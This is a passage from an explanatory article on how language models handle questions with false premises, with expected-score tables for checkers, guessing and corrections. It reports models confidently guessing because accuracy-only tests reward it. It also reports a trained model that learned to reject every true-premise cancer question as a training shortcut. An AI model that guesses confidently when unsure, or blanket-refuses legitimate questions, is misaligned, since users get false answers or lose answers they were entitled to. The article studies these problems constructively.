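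The cancer results may exaggerate the problem. The premise that doctors recommend terminating a pregnancy as part of breast cancer treatment counted as true because the user reported that an oncologist had recommended it. It is doubtful as a general claim, so a model that rejects it isn't clearly wrong. The researchers also checked the automatic marks against human ones for the other three sets, but not for the cancer questions, which require medical expertise.

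These results also weaken part of the case from FalseQA. A model that rejects most claims will correctly answer that tigers don't lay eggs, even if it knows nothing about tigers. Knowledge tests therefore need true claims as well as false ones. The explanations that some models gave, such as that tigers give birth to live young, are better evidence of knowledge than a bare "no".

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Hu and colleagues' method, the results depended on the training questions. On the cancer set, the trained model fully corrected 62% of false premises but rejected every question with a true premise. All the cancer questions in its training had false premises, and the true-premise questions were about other subjects, so the model could succeed in training by objecting to anything about cancer. On the Reddit set, whose training questions included both true and false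 premises, the model answered 92% of true-premise questions normally but corrected only 13% of false premises, down from 20% before training.

### How the base rate changes the result

Whether a checker is worth having depends on how often users' premises are false. Suppose a checker catches 80% of false premises and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions at two rates of false premises: 25%, about the rate on the Reddit forum, and 5%, about the upper estimate for Google searches.

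| Result for 1,000 questions | 25% false | 5% false |
|---|---|---|
| False premises caught | 200 | 40 |
| False premises missed | 50 | 10 |
| True premises wrongly rejected | 75 | 95 |
| Share of objections that are right | 73% | 30% |
| Total failures with the checker | 125 | 105 |
| Total failures if the model accepts every premise | 250 | 50 |

The same checker halves the number of failures on the forum and more than doubles it for the searches. With 5% false premises, 70% of its objections are wrong, so users would soon learn to ignore them. In general, if a share b of questions have a false premise, the share of objections that are right is:

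0.8b / [0.8b + 0.1(1 − b)]

The checker's objections would be right half the time if b were one ninth, or about 11%, and slightly more often than not at the 13% that Wang and colleagues estimated. Their estimate has a wide margin of error because it comes from only 100 questions, on which two annotators agreed 85% of the time. Wang and colleagues also expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where people outside the profession know less.

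A count of failures gives them all equal weight, but supporting a false belief about cancer may do far more harm than raising an unnecessary doubt. At the 5% rate, the checker prevents 40 accepted falsehoods and adds 95 wrong objections. It is still worthwhile if an accepted falsehood is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrong objection.

A gentler reply does less harm when the model is wrong to object. If the checker can't confirm a premise, the model could state what it is assuming and then answer. The user still gets an answer if the premise is true, and at least gets a warning if it is false.

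### Why guessing pays

Models often answer when they should object or admit uncertainty, partly because developers judge them largely by accuracy, which rewards guessing (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Nature, 2026).

On a typical test, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a guess has probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

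Guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, and it raises it whenever there is any chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare a model that signals when it is uncertain with an otherwise identical one that guesses instead. Suppose both answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and the second guesses the other 40 and gets 4 right. The second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, but the second also gives 36 false answers.

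A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score of a guess is:

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure when the penalty is three points.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It extends the argument to training on human feedback. If raters prefer confident answers, a model trained on their ratings will learn to sound confident even when it is unsure.

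### When the right reply is a correction

The best reply to a false-premise question is a correction, but this argument compares only guessing with silence. Suppose a user asks about the plot of a film and gives its release year, and the model assigns a 30% probability to the year being wrong. If the year is right, the model has an 80% chance of describing the plot correctly, and if it is wrong, a 90% chance of giving a good correction. The test gives one point for the appropriate reply.

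| Reply | Chance of being right | Score, no penalty | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | 0.56 | 0.12 | −0.76 |
| Correct the year | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% | 0.27 | −0.46 | −1.92 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A large enough penalty makes abstaining the model's best option, but a penalty of any size leaves correcting the year no better than answering. The penalty applies to both wrong answers and wrong corrections, so whichever of the two replies is more likely to be right always has the higher score.

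If the model is instead 90% sure that the year is wrong, a correction has an expected score of 0.81 and an answer only 0.08, even without a penalty. A test that includes false premises and gives credit for correcting them therefore rewards a model for using what it knows. The reward for guessing explains at most indirectly why models make errors despite knowing better. If nearly all the questions on other tests have true premises, objecting earns almost nothing on those tests, and developers who select models by those scores have little reason to teach them to object. Hu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. False-premise questions rarely appear in ordinary text, they argue, so models get little practice at rejecting them. Both explanations could be true, and fine-tuning on a few hundred examples could help in either case.

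Kalai and colleagues argue that developers should change the scoring of the main tests, because a few added tests for hallucinations can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. For false premises, the main tests would also need questions that call for a correction. They would need true-premise questions too, or they would reward the indiscriminate objections that Wang and colleagues found.

In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues agree that accuracy will never reach 100%, but they point out that gaps in a model's knowledge don't make hallucinations inevitable, because it can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining in those cases doesn't prevent errors that a model makes with high certainty, like those Simhi and colleagues found.

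The expected scores also show only how a score-maximising model would behave, not whether training produces one. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, including some with false premises, and give only one copy credit for corrections. If that copy later corrected more false premises on new topics than the other did, without rejecting more true ones, the scoring would explain the difference.
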